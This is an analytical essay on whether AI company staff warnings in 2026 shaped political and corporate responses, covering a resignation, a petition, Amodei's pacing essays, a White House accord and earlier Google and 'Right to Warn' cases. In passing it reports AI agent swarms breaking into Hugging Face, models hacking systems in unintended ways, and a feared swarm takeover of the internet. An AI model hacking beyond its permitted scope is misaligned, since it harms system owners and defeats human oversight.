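Much of the work in Congress had started earlier. Two bills on frontier AI date from 23 July, five days before the petition, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. One would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The other would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. One of its sponsors, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, also spoke up after Coxon's resignation. On 3 September, Senator Bernie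 Sanders had announced a plan to ban superintelligence. The day after Coxon resigned, two House members announced a bill on rogue AI agents, citing the Hugging Face break-in.

Coxon therefore seems to have brought more politicians into an existing effort. Comparing his case with earlier dissent helps to narrow down why he succeeded. Jan Leike resigned with a public warning in 2024, before AI models had hacked anyone on this scale, and the response was much smaller. The petition "Pacing the Frontier" came after the break-in, but it didn't draw as many politicians either.

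One difference is that the petition was easy to support without doing anything. Coxon accused named companies, and a safety lead still working at one of them said he was right, which gave politicians a claim they could repeat on television.

The public mood had also changed by September. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that in mid-August politicians were talking mainly about data centres, and the break-in was not yet a huge story. New reports then showed that it was worse than people had thought. Sun argued that general hostility to AI companies "collided" with the fear of uncontrollable agents, and that Sanders had done more than anyone to persuade the left that the danger was real. Before that, many on the left had seen safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. Sun is a close observer, but she was recalling events from memory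 and wrongly placed the petition before the break-in.

The timing may also have helped. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterm elections, and two thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Rodriguez, so candidates risked little by agreeing with Coxon. Because all these conditions were present at once, nobody can say how much the response depended on any one of them.

Statements came much faster than laws. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had only one week left before its election break. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The draft, which they hadn't published, would also have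 overridden state AI laws. At the end of November, Amodei was still suggesting what a federal law might contain.

### Amodei's essay and Altman's promise

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had become convinced that AI companies must slow down because AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

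Amodei's essay doesn't name Coxon, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that it repeats his diagnosis point by point and differs only on the remedy. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to regardless of its rivals' actions was letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Slowing down would depend on agreements with other companies and governments. Coxon had called for different conditions, while his former employer mainly offered to let outsiders observe its work.

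The four-day gap suggests that Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared, but he probably didn't change its main argument. Amodei links to METR's investigation of the break-in, published on 26 August, and his plan to embed evaluators would have taken some preparation. His views had also been moving in this direction for months. In June, the month Anthropic called for the option to slow down, he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly backed voluntary slowdowns on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned.

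Amodei's position still changed between June and September. He went from wanting the option to slow down, which is compatible with going at full speed, to saying that companies must slow down. Staff dissent could have helped him take that step by making it less embarrassing, but his stated reasons are enough to explain it.

The July petition had a clearer effect, since it supplied a term that Amodei adopted. He called his goal "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to the petition's website. The term let executives support slower progress without using the word "pause", which many of them disliked. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so some of the petitioners would probably find his policy too weak.

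When CNN asked Amodei about the resignation, he said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He added that Coxon was criticising the whole industry and had called Anthropic the most responsible company in it. That was a generous reading, since Coxon's posts said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. paddo concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. Even so, Amodei did not accept Coxon's conclusion and continued building AI.

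*Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that Altman called the plan for independent evaluators in Amodei's essay "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. He also said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He didn't say who took part, but some of those discussions must have been with staff, since he raised the subject at an employee meeting that week. Staff pressure may have contributed to Altman's position, but his promise on evaluators directly followed Amodei's essay.

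Neither company has fully kept the promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits both with letting evaluators in, but finds that the evaluators have less access than employees because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

### Did the companies have something to sell?

Alberto calls the timing of Amodei's essay "impeccable" in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, because Coxon had made safety a mainstream subject, the hacks had made the danger real to people, and Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down without losing their lead. On this view, Coxon prepared the audience for the essay but didn't change Amodei's mind.

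Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. A company about to go public has good reason to look responsible, and to want rules that would also hold back its competitors. These motives explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions better than Google's. Google has had public shareholders since 2004, and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, also supported Amodei's call.

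Commercial interest and staff opinion are also hard to separate because AI companies compete so fiercely for researchers. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates had told them this.

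Amodei has an interest in telling this story, because it supports his claim that Anthropic makes its rivals more responsible. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in, which would give the other company a false idea of what recruits want. But if Amodei is roughly right, researchers can influence companies without a petition or a resignation, by explaining why they turned down a job. An executive who backs slower progress to keep worried researchers from leaving is responding to dissent as well as acting out of commercial interest.

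### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

President Trump addressed his reply on 14 September to the executives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, and called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If Coxon influenced his reply at all, it was by helping to create the publicity that the executives then added to. China was no more enthusiastic, and Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

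Fifteen days later Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four commitments. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed, although he had opposed the restrictive approach to AI that many of the petitioners favoured.

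The accord calls for companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, after a series of such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The outside auditor resembles the evaluators in Amodei's plan. But none of the four commitments would slow AI development or protect staff who raise concerns. The passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* refer to giving customers and the public confidence, and don't mention employees' warnings.

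NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors. A company could therefore meet it by hiring an undemanding auditor. The petitioners had asked the government to help develop ways to control the speed of the whole industry, but the accord covers how each company should check its own work.

### A delay worth two or three days

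On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better protection for its models and better alignment. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. Nobody involved appears to have credited the staff who spoke out in September.

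The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Other research at Anthropic continues while the training run waits, so most of the six weeks isn't lost. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay's effect.

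Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimated that if the company kept doing this as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The shorter wait has a larger effect because it would apply to every new frontier model and interrupt the process by which each model helps build the next.

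Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* suggests that Anthropic had a commercial motive for delaying the training run. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The company had released new models in September and November as usual, and nobody outside it could check when the run would otherwise have started.

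The blog's best evidence partly counts against its theory. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its listing documents on 26 October, in a section on risks to investors, so it must have made the decision before then, when the delay would have looked like a cost. An October decision is also closer to the events of September, which makes staff influence a little more plausible. But in the filing Anthropic gave protection against theft as its reason, which it would have wanted even if nobody had resigned.

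### The letters of 2018 and 2024

The best evidence that staff can change a company's decision comes from Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked him to cancel Google's contract and promise that the company would never build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

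The evidence of staff influence is much stronger here than in 2026. The employees asked for something specific and got most of it within about two months, and Greene reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google had no comparable accident to respond to, and it gave up military business it had hoped would grow.

The Google employees who opposed Project Maven wrote their letter for circulation inside the company, and The New York Times obtained a copy. Reporters had already revealed Google's part in the project, and they later published internal emails about what the contract might be worth. Leaks added to the staff pressure, so Maven doesn't show what the signatures would have achieved alone.

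Google's concession didn't last. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2026 it made a deal with the US military for classified work. The employees had won a company policy, which later managers could change without asking anyone.

The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had a slower and less certain effect. Its signatories asked companies for voluntary commitments, but the more lasting response to the problem they described came from legislators. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers eleven months after the letter, and California passed a narrower law in September 2025.

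Other events also drew attention to the same problem. Vox had published OpenAI's exit contracts a few weeks before the letter. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator about the company's confidentiality agreements, and Grassley wrote to Altman about them in August. The letter probably helped show that the problem went beyond one company's contracts, but the contracts gave legislators specific terms to forbid. Here again, an opinion and a disclosed document seem to have achieved more together than the opinion could have alone.

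### Do insiders' warnings change public opinion?

The 2026 polling figure doesn't show whether staff speaking out changed public opinion. The two thirds of Americans who think AI is moving too fast may think so because of what Coxon said, the hacking, or a data centre proposed near their home. Many of them probably thought so before Coxon resigned.

Experiments can separate these causes better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk or described its immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Warnings can therefore affect opinion, at least for the length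 of a survey. The experiments did not test whether it matters that the speaker works at an AI company.

A 2023 survey comes closer to measuring how the public responds to a real statement by insiders. The research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults days after company leaders and academics declared that AI might cause human extinction. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but that 68% would say they worried about AI no more than a little in their daily lives. Many people will evidently agree with an alarming statement without worrying much about it, which may be why politicians can ignore a popular petition for so long.

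To measure the influence of insiders, researchers could show everyone the same warning and randomly vary who gave it. One group might read that it came from an engineer who had just left Anthropic, another that it came from an engineer who still worked there, and a third that it came from a university professor. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Adding a group who read about the Hugging Face break-in first would test whether people take an insider more seriously after something has gone wrong.
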